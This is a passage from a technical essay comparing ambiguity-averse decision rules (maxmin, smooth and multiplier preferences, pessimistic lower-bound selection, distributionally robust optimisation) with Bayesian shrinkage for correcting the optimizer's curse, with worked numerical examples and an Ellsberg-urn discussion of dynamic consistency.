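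For a project, let q be normal with mean V and standard deviation σ. Moving its mean to m carries a penalty of (m − V)²/(2θσ²). The adversary minimises m plus this penalty, which gives m = V − θσ². The penalty is then θσ²/2, and the total is V − θσ²/2, the same score as in the smooth model. No other change to q gives a lower total, by an identity central to Strzalecki's (2007) analysis in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*. (His θ is the inverse of the one used here.) If the adversary instead faces a fixed limit η on relative entropy, the score is V − σ√(2η), which is the maxmin score with z = √(2η). The three families therefore give only two different scores.

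The axioms of the variational family weaken certainty-independence. If f and g are both mixed with a constant act, replacing that act with another constant act must not change their ranking, but changing the proportions of the mixture may. The size of the stakes can therefore matter. Under the multiplier penalty with θ = 0.1, an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4 scores 11.2 and ranks above an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, which scores 9.95. If both estimates and both standard errors are ten times larger, the scores are 40 and 95, so the order reverses. Maxmin and shrinkage would both keep the order, provided the prior is also scaled up by ten. Estimation error is no worse a problem in a company whose projects and errors have all grown in proportion, so this feature of the multiplier penalty has nothing to do with correcting for it.

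Strzalecki showed that multiplier preferences are the variational preferences that also satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle and two of Savage's more technical axioms. They can satisfy that principle, even though Ellsberg's urn is the standard violation of it, because a person with these preferences obeys expected utility when comparing uncertain acts with each other and when comparing lotteries with known odds, but is more cautious about the uncertain acts. Without the lotteries, the person's choices are the same as those of an expected utility maximiser with more risk aversion. If a company chooses only among noisy projects, nobody could tell from its choices whether it is averse to ambiguity or just to variance.

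### The penalties beside shrinkage

Shrinkage lowers an estimate by (V − m0)σ²/(τ² + σ²), maxmin by zσ, and the smooth and multiplier models by θσ²/2. When the standard errors are equal, none of these methods changes the company's choice among the projects, as the first section showed.

When the standard errors are unequal, the methods give different corrections. The table shows how much each method subtracts from an estimate of 2 when the prior has mean 0 and τ = 1. With z = 1 and θ = 2, all three subtract the same amount when the standard error is 1.

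| Standard error | Shrinkage | Maxmin, z = 1 | Smooth or multiplier, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

The last rows matter most. Shrinkage never lowers an estimate by more than 2, the distance to the prior mean, because the company should still expect a project it has learned almost nothing about to be typical. Both penalties grow without limit, so a project studied poorly enough ranks below any well-studied one, however bad the well-studied one is.

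For small errors, the smooth penalty has a better shape than the maxmin penalty. Tweedie's formula implies that, under any smooth prior, the Bayesian markdown on a very precise estimate is roughly proportional to σ². The smooth penalty is also proportional to σ², whereas the maxmin penalty is proportional to σ. Suppose true values are positive and their density falls off exponentially, in proportion to e^(−λμ). Multiplying this by the normal density of the estimate gives a normal curve centred on V − λσ² and cut off at zero. As long as that centre is several standard errors above zero, the posterior mean is almost exactly V − λσ². A company with θ = 2λ then applies the same markdown to every project, whatever its standard error and however many projects there are.

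This is the best case for the claim that ambiguity aversion reproduces the correction, but it has two limits. First, the penalty is again too large when the standard error is large. With λ = 1 and an estimate of 5, the posterior mean and the penalised score are both 4.0 if the standard error is 1. If the standard error is 2, the posterior mean is 2.0 and the penalised score is 1. If it is 3, they are 1.4 and −4. Second, the right θ depends on how common very good projects are. A person's dislike of unknown odds would match it only by luck, and the same person would need a different θ in an industry with a different λ.

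The ambiguity models can make many of the same choices as shrinkage without matching it exactly. In the previous section, shrinkage with m0 = 0 and τ = 1 ranked an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 above an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. It also ranked an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 2 above an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. A maxmin company makes both choices if z is between 0.67 and 2.67, and a smooth one does if θ is between 0.53 and 2.13. In the raffle with one book and 1,000 widgets, subtracting two standard errors cuts the chance of ending up with a widget from more than 99% to about 12%. Shrinkage does better, but the penalty captures most of the benefit without requiring a prior.

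### Below-average estimates

Shrinkage and ambiguity aversion both lower scores when estimates are above the prior mean, as every estimate that mattered has been so far. When estimates are below the prior mean, shrinkage raises scores. Suppose again that m0 = 0 and τ = 1, and that one project has an estimate of −2 with a standard error of 2, while another has an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinkage moves the estimates to −0.4 and −0.8, so the noisier project ranks first, because there is a fair chance that its bad estimate was a mistake. Subtracting one standard error moves them to −4 and −1.5. No positive z or θ can give the shrinkage order, because the noisier project has the lower estimate and also gets the larger penalty.

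Someone picking the best of many options will rarely meet this problem. If estimates are equally likely to fall on either side of m0, all of them fall below it one time in four with two projects and about one time in a thousand with ten. The problem is more serious for a company deciding which projects to drop, because ambiguity aversion leads it to drop those it knows least about rather than those it knows to be poor, which a Bayesian company would drop.

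Maxmin can appear to shrink in both directions in portfolio research because it shrinks the investor's holdings. The conference abstract *Portfolio selection with parameter uncertainty* reports that, in several special cases, the best portfolio under the multi-prior model amounts to moving the usual mean-variance portfolio towards the risk-free asset or the portfolio with the least variance. An investor who expects a poor return can sell the asset short, and for a short seller the worst case is a high return, so maxmin makes short positions smaller as well as long ones. A company that can only accept or reject a project has nothing like a short sale, so its worst case always lies below the estimate.

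### Correcting twice

The score V − θσ²/2 came from a belief that the true value is normally distributed around V. That is the posterior of someone with an infinitely wide prior, who has made no correction for selection. In the smooth model, such a correction belongs in M, the person's probability over distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of M, which represents information, from φ, which represents taste, as a main advantage of their model. In one of their examples, the decision-maker updates M on past data before applying φ.

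If a company has a prior and follows this advice, it will shrink its estimates and then apply φ to the result. The posterior variance is wσ², where w is the shrinkage weight, so the score is m̂ − θwσ²/2. In the second pair of projects above, the noisy project has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a posterior variance of 0.8, while the precise one has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. With θ = 1, their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the company now picks the precise project and gives up 0.2 on average. Its forecast is also too low, because the posterior mean was already right on average. Ellsberg's imagined critic complained of this double-counting.

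Defenders might answer that real people don't form correct posteriors, and that a crude penalty is better than none. In a LessWrong post, So8res similarly suggests that planning for the least convenient world may offset a tendency to be overconfident, but warns about just-so stories. The same post gives an example of caution that needs no special attitude to ambiguity. A bookmaker offers you even odds on one of two tennis players, and you know only that one of them is much stronger. The bookmaker may know which, so the offer is evidence that you would be backing the weaker player. A Bayesian who accounts for this will turn down the bet. Likewise, someone who has already allowed for selection among noisy estimates has nothing left to correct by disliking ambiguity.

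The company could also apply ambiguity aversion earlier, when it estimates the values, in the hope that cautious estimation would produce shrinkage. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, derived the best estimators for a researcher who fears that the statistical model is wrong and judges each estimator by its penalised worst-case loss. If the loss is squared error and the researcher places no constraints on how the model might be wrong, the maximum likelihood estimator is still optimal in large samples. With normal errors, that estimator is V. The researcher also takes the worst case over every possible true value, so there is no prior mean to shrink towards, and squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. The markdown in the ambiguity models arises because the company wants high values, whereas shrinkage comes from information about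 which values are common.

### Penalties that grow with the number of options

Without a prior, a company can use a fixed z to protect its forecasts only up to a certain number of projects. If the projects are equally good and have equal errors, the expected disappointment is 2.04σ with 30 projects and 3.2σ with 1,000. A markdown of two standard errors is therefore about right for 30 projects, but it leaves the forecast too high by 1.2σ with 1,000 and too low by about 0.5σ with ten. If the projects differ in quality, the required markdown is smaller. With τ = σ, two standard errors are right for about 250 projects.

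An obvious repair is to let z grow with N. The chance that a normal error exceeds z standard errors is less than e^(−z²/2), so the chance that any of N errors does is less than N times that. Setting N·e^(−z²/2) equal to 5% gives

z = √(2 ln(N/0.05))

With this z, the company can be at least 95% sure that no project's lower bound is above its true value. z is 2.72 for 2 projects and 3.90 for 100.

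Now suppose project A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and project B has an estimate of 13 with a standard error of 2.

| Number of projects | z | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 7.28 | 7.57 | B |
| 100 | 3.90 | 6.10 | 5.20 | A |

B leads A by 3 before the penalty, which reduces that lead by z. A therefore overtakes B once z passes 3, which happens when the fifth project is added, even if the other projects are hopeless. If there are 98 other projects and A ranks first, the company funds A. If the 98 projects it didn't want are then withdrawn, it switches to B, although it has learned nothing new about A or B. The choice depends even more on the number of projects if a joint 95% ellipsoid replaces the separate bounds, because the ellipsoid's radius grows from 2.4 standard errors for 2 projects to 11.2 for 100.

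This is menu dependence, and the standard axioms rule it out. In all three families, a person has one complete and transitive ranking of acts that doesn't depend on which acts are on offer. Anyone who takes A when B is available must therefore rank A at least as high as B, and can't strictly prefer B when only those two remain. Andrews and colleagues say the usual procedure is to define preferences over a large collection of options, including ones that may not be feasible, and then apply them to the feasible ones. If the company had a different set C for each menu, it would satisfy the axioms within each menu, but the axioms would no longer connect its choices across menus. Letting θ grow with N doesn't help either. In the smooth model, Klibanoff and colleagues add an axiom that attitudes stay the same when information changes, and a θ that depends on the length of the list isn't an attitude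 in that sense.

Bayes' rule does not have the same defect when the prior is known, since the posterior means of A and B then depend only on their own estimates and errors. A ranks higher whenever τ² is less than 9 − m0. If the company has to estimate m0 and τ from all 100 projects, the other 98 do affect the order. For example, A ranks higher if the company estimates that m0 = 5 and τ = 1, but B does if it estimates that m0 = 5 and τ = 3. The 98 affect the order through their estimates, which are evidence about the industry. The company would still have that evidence if the 98 were withdrawn, so their withdrawal would not make it switch between A and B.

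So a fixed penalty satisfies the axioms but is the wrong size for most lists. Tuning the penalty to the length of the list gives a sensible guarantee but violates the axioms. Shrinkage avoids this tradeoff because its markdown depends on the estimate, not on the length of the list.

### Ambiguity about the prior

The company's remaining doubt is about the prior itself, and the ambiguity models fit this doubt more naturally. Suppose the company knows τ but knows only that m0 lies between m_L and m_H. Project i has a posterior mean of w_iV_i + (1 − w_i)m0, which rises with m0, so the lowest value for every project is at m_L. Maxmin over the prior mean is therefore the same as shrinkage towards the lowest plausible m0.

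Compared with shrinkage towards the middle of the range, this subtracts an extra (1 − w)(m_H − m_L)/2. This penalty is larger for noisier projects, as in any ambiguity-averse rule, but it never exceeds half the width of the range, so a badly studied project no longer scores arbitrarily low. Adding options with no bearing on m0 doesn't change the ranking of the others. The smooth model gives similar results. If the company's uncertainty about m0 is normal with standard deviation ν, the extra penalty is θ(1 − w)²ν²/2, which is tiny for precise projects and at most θν²/2 for noisy ones.

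Caution about m0 can still be a mistake. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the truth is 0, maxmin uses −1, and in the previous section a company with that prior passed over a project worth 1.0 for one worth 0.8. If the range runs from 0 to 2 and the truth is 0, maxmin uses the correct prior and avoids the much larger loss from assuming 2. A company willing to put probabilities on the values in the range would do better on average by using those probabilities, as in a hierarchical model.

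When τ is uncertain, the worst prior is no longer the same for every project. A small τ pulls estimates strongly towards m0, which lowers those above m0 and raises those below it. Suppose m0 = 0, both projects have a standard error of 1, and τ lies between 0.5 and 2. A project with an estimate of 2 has its lowest value, 0.4, when τ = 0.5, while a project with an estimate of −1 has its lowest value, −0.8, when τ = 2. The company therefore scores the two projects under different assumptions about how much true values vary.

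Epstein and Schneider (2008), in *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing*, found the same asymmetry, with investors reacting more strongly to bad news than to good news when they don't know how reliable the news is. A thought experiment in a 2004 draft by Epstein and Schneider shows why. A coin toss decides whether one ball in an urn is black or white. The urn also holds either two or six other balls, half of them black and half white. Someone draws a black ball. The chance that the coin-toss ball is black is now 2/3 if there are two others and 4/7 if there are six. A maxmin bettor values a bet that the coin-toss ball is black at 4/7, treating the draw as weak evidence, and a bet that it is white at 1/3, treating the same draw as strong evidence. For the company, if m0 = 0, τ = 1 and the standard error can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, an estimate of 2 scores 0.4 and an estimate of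 −2 scores −1.6.

For someone picking a single project, the inconsistency is less harmful than it looks. Suppose the company considers every combination of m0 between m_L and m_H and τ between τ_L and τ_H. A project with an estimate above m_L gets its lowest score from m_L and τ_L, and that score is still above m_L, while a project with an estimate below m_L scores below m_L. So as long as at least one estimate exceeds m_L, the company picks the same project as a Bayesian with the single prior (m_L, τ_L), and the conflicting values of τ affect only how the other projects are ranked.

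This no longer holds if the plausible priors don't include every combination of m0 and τ. Suppose the company thinks that either m0 = 0 and τ = 0.5, or m0 = −2 and τ = 2. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 is worth 0.6 under the first prior and 2.0 under the second. An estimate of 4 with a standard error of 4 is worth 0.06 under the first and −0.8 under the second. Both are contenders, and their worst priors differ. When investors can combine assets into a portfolio, the result may not fit any single prior. Wang (2005), in *A shrinkage approach to model uncertainty and asset allocation*, found that investors averse to uncertainty about a standard asset-pricing model hold a portfolio that is not mean-variance efficient for any predictive distribution.

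Maxmin over priors does guarantee that the company's expected disappointment isn't positive, provided the correct prior is among those it considers. Each project's score is then a forecast no higher than the project's correct posterior mean, which is right on average for whichever project the company picks. This holds for any number of projects, without a z that depends on that number. However, the forecasts are usually too low, and a wider set of priors makes them lower.

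## When worst-case rules provably choose better

A company without a prior cannot calculate posterior means to compare a cautious rule against. It can still ask how much regret the rule might cause, whatever the true values are. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about this regret. Many concern the rule of picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which machine-learning researchers call pessimism.

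### A bound on regret

Give each project an error margin e_i, such as z standard errors, and suppose that every true value lies within its margin of the estimate. Let p be the project with the highest lower bound, V_p − e_p, and let b again be the project with the highest true value. Then

μ_p ≥ V_p − e_p ≥ V_b − e_b ≥ μ_b − 2e_b

The first inequality holds because p's estimate is at most e_p too high, the second because p has the highest lower bound, and the third because b's estimate is at most e_b too low. The regret, μ_b − μ_p, is therefore at most twice the error margin of the best project. The number of other projects affects this bound only through z, which must grow, though only slowly, with N for all the margins to hold at once.

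In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this inequality a folklore result whose origin they could not trace. The same steps work with any project i in place of b, so the chosen project is worth at least μ_i − 2e_i for every i. A well-studied project that is nearly as good as the best one therefore also limits the regret.

Similar arguments give bounds for the company that takes the highest estimate and for an optimistic one that takes the highest upper bound, V_i + e_i.

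| Rule | Regret is at most |
|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | Twice the margin of the best project |
| Highest estimate | The margin of the best project plus the margin of the chosen one |
| Highest upper bound | Twice the margin of the chosen project |

The three rules differ only if the options have different margins, and the strength of each bound then depends on which option's margin it contains. When there are many noisy options, the one with the highest estimate usually has a wide margin, so the second and third bounds are weak in the same cases where the optimizer's curse is strong.

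In the raffle with one book and 1,000 widgets, setting z = √(2 ln(1,001/0.05)) = 4.45 makes it at least 95% likely that all the margins hold. The book's margin is 4.45 and each widget's is 17.8. If they all hold, the lower-bound rule limits the winner's regret to 8.9. Taking a widget would mean a regret of 9, so she must take the book. With the highest-estimate rule, the bound on her regret if she takes a widget is 22.3, which doesn't rule out taking one because the most she can lose is 9.

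### Equal worst cases

These bounds depend on which options have wide margins. If one asks only for the worst case over all possible true values, pessimism loses its advantage. Xiao and colleagues studied a decision-maker who has n_i noisy observations of each option i and can't collect more. True values lie between 0 and 1, and a single observation has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average μ̂_i of the observations has a standard error of about 1/√n_i. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest value of

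μ̂_i + α/√n_i

A negative α gives the lower-bound rule with z = −α, zero gives the highest estimate, and a positive α gives the optimistic rule.

Let n_min be the number of observations of the least-studied option. Xiao and colleagues proved that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min, and that for any α between −√(2 ln(N/δ)) and √(2 ln(N/δ)), the regret never exceeds 12√(ln(N/δ)/n_min), where δ is a small number that depends on N and n_min. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means their worst-case regret is not much above the lowest possible.

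The lower bound comes from a case that no rule can handle well. Suppose the least-studied option is equally likely to be better or worse than the others by about one standard error. Even a Bayesian who knows these odds will often choose wrongly, and a rule's worst-case regret can't be smaller than its average regret over the two possibilities.

A result that holds "up to a logarithmic factor" can hide differences that matter in practice. Suppose one project is worth exactly 0 and the other has an estimate with a standard error of 1. A company that follows the neutral rule, taking the second project whenever its estimate is positive, has a worst-case regret of 0.17. Its worst-case regret rises to 0.51 if it requires an estimate above 1, and to 1.05 if it requires an estimate above 2. Optimism of the same strength leads to the same worst-case regret, so the neutral rule has the lowest worst-case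 regret in this simple choice.

### Worst value and worst regret

Ambiguity-averse rules guard against low values, which can lead to a different choice than guarding against high regret. In an example from *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025), a decision-maker uses a normally distributed estimate of a treatment's effect to choose whether to adopt the treatment. Someone who maximises the worst value over a confidence interval adopts it only if the lower bound is above zero. Someone who minimises the worst regret over a two-sided interval adopts it whenever the estimate is positive, whatever the confidence level. The treatment might be harmful, but it might equally be very good, and the regret from rejecting a very good treatment counts as much as the regret from adopting a harmful one.

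The same is true of two noisy projects with separate intervals, since the project with the higher estimate always has the smaller worst regret. This can fail with three or more options, where an option's worst regret is the highest upper bound among the other options minus its own lower bound. For example, suppose a book has an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 1, two widgets have estimates of 14 and 13.5 and standard errors of 4, and each interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate.

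| Prize | Interval | Worst regret, book and widget A only | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 8 to 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Widget A | 6 to 22 | 6 | 15.5 |
| Widget B | 5.5 to 21.5 | – | 16.5 |

When the only prizes are widget A and the book, the winner takes widget A. Adding widget B makes her take the book, because whichever widget she chose, the other might turn out to be much better. When there are many equally noisy options, the highest upper bound among the others is about the same whichever option she takes, so minimising worst-case regret comes close to picking the option with the highest lower bound. This reason for pessimism applies to choices among many noisy options, but not to choices between two. Minimising worst-case regret also makes choices menu-dependent, since adding widget B changes her choice between widget A and the book even though she doesn't choose widget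 B.

### Which options the data cover

Xiao and colleagues also derived bounds for particular instances, where an instance is a set of true values and the number of observations of each option. Pessimism does well whenever at least one good option is well studied. Optimism does well when there is a good option and every worse option is well studied, because then no bad option has a high upper bound. Taking the highest estimate has a small bound only if a good option and every worse option are well studied.

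The condition for pessimism is much easier to meet. Suppose that m of the N options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. The bound for pessimism is then lower than the bounds for the other two rules unless the well-studied options are exactly the m worst. The probability that they are is 1/2 when one option out of two is well studied, 1/6 for two out of four and 1/252 for five out of ten.

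Bounds can be loose, so Xiao and colleagues measured the actual regret in simulations. With 100 options whose true values were spaced 0.01 apart, pessimism did best when either the best or the tenth-best option had 30% of the data and the others shared the rest equally. Optimism did best when the best option, or each of the ten best, had very little data. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did better than the other on half of the instances.

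In another set of simulations, they varied the number of options and counted how often each rule had the lowest average regret. As they added options, the share of instances in which pessimism did best quickly approached one. This finding depends heavily on how they drew the instances. They spread the true values evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, added a little noise, and then gave a random half or quarter of the options 100 observations each and the rest fewer.

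Because the well-studied options are chosen at random, good options are as likely to be well studied as bad ones. However many options there are, the best well-studied one ranks about second overall on average if half are well studied, and about fourth if a quarter are. Adding options within a fixed range of values also brings the top ones closer together, so the pessimist loses less by ignoring the poorly studied ones. The highest noisy estimate becomes more misleading as options are added. Adding options would not have helped pessimism in this way if the data collectors had systematically neglected the best options, or if one neglected option had been far better than all the others.

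The count also doesn't measure the size of each win. A rule that wins 99 times by a small amount and loses once by a large amount can have the higher average regret.

Shrinkage would also have done well on these instances, although Xiao and colleagues did not include it. The true values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The estimate for an option with a single observation of 3 would shrink to about 0.56, so a Bayesian would also almost always choose a well-studied option. Pessimism works here because the true values vary much less than the noisiest estimates do, and a prior can express this.

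Whether pessimism helps a real company depends on how its data came about. If the company has mostly studied projects that experienced staff thought promising, a good option is probably among the well-studied ones. If its records mostly cover old projects and the new ones are better, pessimism will keep it choosing the old ones.

### No rule is best everywhere

Xiao and colleagues proved that with fixed data, no rule can come close to the lowest achievable regret on every instance, even with two options. Some rules do this in the long run in online problems, where the decision-maker keeps collecting data. The proof's benchmark for each instance is the lowest regret of any rule whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum. Without that restriction, the benchmark would be zero wherever option 1 is better, because "always choose option 1" has no regret there.

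The proof uses two mirror-image instances. Option 1 is better by some amount in the first, and option 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that favours option 1 by a fixed margin does very well in the first instance and badly in the second, and the opposite rule does the reverse. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on testing one hypothesis against another, implies that the best compromise is to take the option with the higher estimate. If the gap between the options is three standard errors of the difference, this compromise picks the worse option about once in 740 choices, while a rule that favours the better option by a margin of one standard error does so about once in 32,000. The ratio of these error rates is 43. It rises to 290 when the gap is five standard errors, and it grows without limit as data accumulate.

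These ratios are large because the benchmark regrets are tiny, and a company that errs once in 740 choices has little reason to mind. The theorem shows that no rule is nearly best everywhere in relative terms, but it gives no reason to prefer or avoid caution.

Xiao and colleagues note that pessimism fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and avoids the optimizer's curse, but that "a pure statistical decision theoretic justification" was still lacking. They propose judging a rule by its regret divided by the difficulty of the instance. They measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best option's value when one is told which option is best. This is roughly the best option's standard error, so the criterion resembles the inequality at the start of this section.

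By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one option is better by 0.1 and has 10,000 observations, while the other has only one. Taking the higher estimate gives the wrong option about 46% of the time, and more data on the better option would hardly help. With the penalty that Xiao and colleagues use in their proof, pessimism gives the wrong option about once in 2,000 choices.

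However, this result depends heavily on the choice of criterion. If the best option is poorly studied, the criterion classes the instance as difficult and discounts the pessimistic rule's failure to choose it. With two options, one could instead divide by the standard error of the worse option. The optimistic rule would then do better, because it errs only by choosing the worse option, and its regret is at most twice that option's margin. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism. It shows that pessimism works well when the data are informative about the best option, and leaves the decision-maker to judge whether that is likely.

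### Large samples and smooth problems

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves a result that favours the neutral rule. Here the decision is a continuous quantity, such as how much stock to order, and one sample is informative about every possible order. The plain method is to choose the quantity that would have done best on the sample. A robust method changes this slightly, for example by optimising for the worst distribution in a small set around the data, and the set shrinks as the sample grows.

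Near the best quantity, value falls off with the square of the distance, so missing the optimum by x gives a regret of about hx² for some constant h. Sampling error makes the plain method miss by a random amount with mean zero and variance s²/n, where s is a constant. A robust method adds a systematic shift d, and the average regret becomes

h(s²/n + d²)

With h = s = 1 and n = 100, the plain method has an average regret of 0.01. A shift of 0.01 raises this to 0.0101, and a shift of 0.1, the same size as the sampling error, raises it to 0.02. The shift also makes the regret more variable. Lam proved that, to leading order in large samples, no robust method of this kind lowers the average regret, the average squared regret or any other measure that weights larger regrets at least in proportion to their size.

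Lam reconciles this with the finding that ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, can always reduce average error. The reduction is of order 1/n², which is negligible compared with a regret of order 1/n.

The theorem is weaker evidence against caution than it looks, because it applies equally to Bayesian methods. In Lam's setting, a Bayesian solution performs the same as the plain one to leading order, since a large sample overwhelms the prior. So little error remains that no correction can help much. The optimizer's curse is worst in the opposite case, when there are many options and little data on each. Choosing one project from a list also isn't a smooth problem, because there are no intermediate options between one project and the next.

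Lam lists several other exceptions. With small samples, some methods consistently beat the plain one. In some nonsmooth problems, a robust method can reduce regret from order 1/√n to order 1/n. When a company solves many similar problems at once, it can help to shrink their solutions towards a pooled estimate, as empirical Bayes does for a list of projects.

### Stated values that seldom disappoint

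Distributionally robust optimisation is maxmin expected utility with a set of distributions built around a sample. It chooses the decision with the highest expected value under the worst distribution in the set, and that worst-case value serves as a forecast of the decision's true expected value. Its best-established guarantee is that if the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the forecast is no higher than the true expected value at least 95% of the time.

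Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, looked for the least pessimistic forecast that protects against out-of-sample disappointment, which they define as the probability that a decision's true expected value is worse than its forecast value. If the forecast is a plain sample average, this probability stays near one half however large the sample, even for a decision fixed in advance. They required it to fall exponentially, at rate r per observation, whatever the true distribution. For every possible sample, the least pessimistic forecast that meets this requirement is the worst-case expected value over all distributions within relative entropy r of the observed frequencies.

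The worst case depends on the direction in which one measures relative entropy. Suppose a project has succeeded in every trial so far. Under the more common direction, the set contains only distributions in which failure is impossible, so the worst case is the same as the sample. Under the direction that Van Parys and colleagues derive, the probability of success could be as low as e^(−r), or 95% if r is 0.05, so the worst case allows for failure even though none has occurred yet.

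This protection requires a large markdown that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For small r, the markdown is about √(2r) times the standard deviation of a single observation. With r = 0.05, that is about 3 standard errors after 100 observations and about 32 after 10,000. The probability of disappointment after T observations is then at most (T + 1)^d e^(−rT), where d is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and r = 0.05, this bound exceeds one at 100 observations, which makes it useless, but it is below 3% at 300. A company that accepts a constant 5% risk of disappointment could use a markdown that shrinks with the standard error.

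The bound doesn't depend on how many decisions the company considers, because disappointment with any of them requires the same event, that the observed frequencies are far from the true distribution. This helps when all the plans depend on one uncertain quantity, such as demand. But the bound weakens as the number of possible outcomes grows. N separate projects that can each succeed or fail have 2^N joint outcomes, or 1,024 for ten projects, so the bound soon becomes useless as projects are added.

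Van Parys and colleagues prove that a worst-case method is optimal, but their result is about the stated value of the choice. It is compatible with Lam's proof that the method can't improve on plain optimisation, which is about the choice's true value.

### Choosing for the best guarantee

In some decisions the goal is the guarantee itself, which links the forecast and the choice again. Andrews and Chen study an analyst who recommends an action together with a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss, or equivalently a lower bound on the value, that holds with probability of at least, say, 95%. They prove that for any such recommendation, choosing a suitable confidence set and taking the action with the best worst case over it gives a certificate that is at least as tight.

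Consider again an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4 and an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent, subtracting 1.95 standard errors from each gives floors of 4.2 and 8.0, which hold jointly with 95% probability. An analyst who recommends the higher estimate can promise only 4.2, while one who recommends the higher floor can promise 8.0 with the same confidence. The second analyst's promise can never be lower than the first's, because the second always picks the highest floor. In an application to choosing which language model should answer a query, Andrews and Chen found cases in which the model with the lower but more precise estimate gave the better guarantee.

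Their theorem doesn't single out the lower-bound rule, because it doesn't determine which confidence set to use. Subtracting 6.6 from both estimates also gives joint 95% floors, and the higher estimate then has the higher floor, 5.4. For these estimates, the floor of 8.0 is better. But if the noisy estimate had been 20, the equal margin would have given a floor of 13.4 and the other method 12.2, so neither method is better for all data.

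Certificates are most useful when the company has a safe alternative. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and the company's existing product is worth exactly 0.6. If the company switches only when the 95% floor of the recommended project is at least 0.6, its average value can't be below 0.57 under any true distribution, because the certificate fails at most 5% of the time and the company then loses at most 0.6. The company needs to know nothing about the analyst's methods except that the certificate is valid.

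But a company that considered only this worst-case average would never switch, since keeping the product guarantees 0.6. Andrews and Chen therefore model a decision-maker who gives weight to both the worst case and an expected value. Under their assumptions, this person either never adopts, or adopts whenever the floor exceeds the safe value and perhaps sometimes when it falls slightly short. Here, ambiguity aversion leads to good use of data only when combined with expected-value reasoning.

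### When the margins are wrong

All these guarantees depend on error margins that contain the true values, but standard errors measure only random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the gains with a predictive model of what would have happened under other decisions.

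Many researchers split the data and train one model to choose with and another to forecast with, but this works only if the second model's estimates are unbiased. If both models overestimate the same option by 0.3, perhaps because both leave out the same factor, the second model repeats the first one's error. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the models are accurate on past data, stable and well calibrated. One cause is regularisation, which pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce. This makes a bad option that has rarely been tried look better than it is, so an optimiser will tend to choose it.

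Bastani and colleagues tested this on assigning refugees to cities to raise employment. In their simulated data, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real data range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, and after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original research teams produced new estimates that don't rely on such a model. A cautious rule can treat a biased estimate as reliable because its margin of error is narrow, and subtracting two standard errors offers little protection if the bias is ten standard errors.

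A worst-case method can also use the wrong set of distributions. In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026), Rahimian and Mehrotra study a seller who sets prices and stock levels together. A higher price lowers demand, so the plausible demand distributions depend on the decision. Rahimian and Mehrotra compared two robust methods, one whose set of distributions moves with the price and one whose set stays fixed. Both plan for the worst case, but the fixed set's worst case doesn't reflect how the chosen price affects demand. Letting the set move reduced disappointment by up to 65% and improved performance on new data by up to 11% on average, though computing took 2 to 25 times as long on medium and large problems.

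## Dynamic consistency: do ambiguity-averse plans survive new information?

So far the company has made a single choice from a fixed set of estimates. In practice, a company usually selects in stages. It gathers rough estimates, draws up a shortlist, runs a pilot and only then commits its money. It therefore has to compare plans, such as "fund the new project if the pilot goes well", and it must still want to carry out its plan when the pilot is over. Critics of ambiguity aversion say that an ambiguity-averse company may not. Their standard example adds one piece of news to Ellsberg's urn.

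### The urn as a decision tree

Someone draws a ball from the urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and tells the agent only whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 100 dollars. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and gets 100 dollars if the bet is correct.

Planning to bet on black amounts to Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning in the worst case. Planning to bet on red amounts to his bet on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of 1/3, so a maxmin agent who considers every possible mixture plans to bet on black.

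Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + k) by Bayes' rule, which ranges from 1/3 when k is 60 to 1 when k is 0. The chance of black ranges from 2/3 to 0. The worst-case chance is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red. Planning black and then switching gives the same result as planning red, which the agent had valued half as much as planning black.

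The agent switches because the payment for yellow was a hedge. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so a low chance of drawing black meant a high chance of drawing yellow. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the hedge is gone, and a bet on black will probably lose if the urn holds very few black balls.

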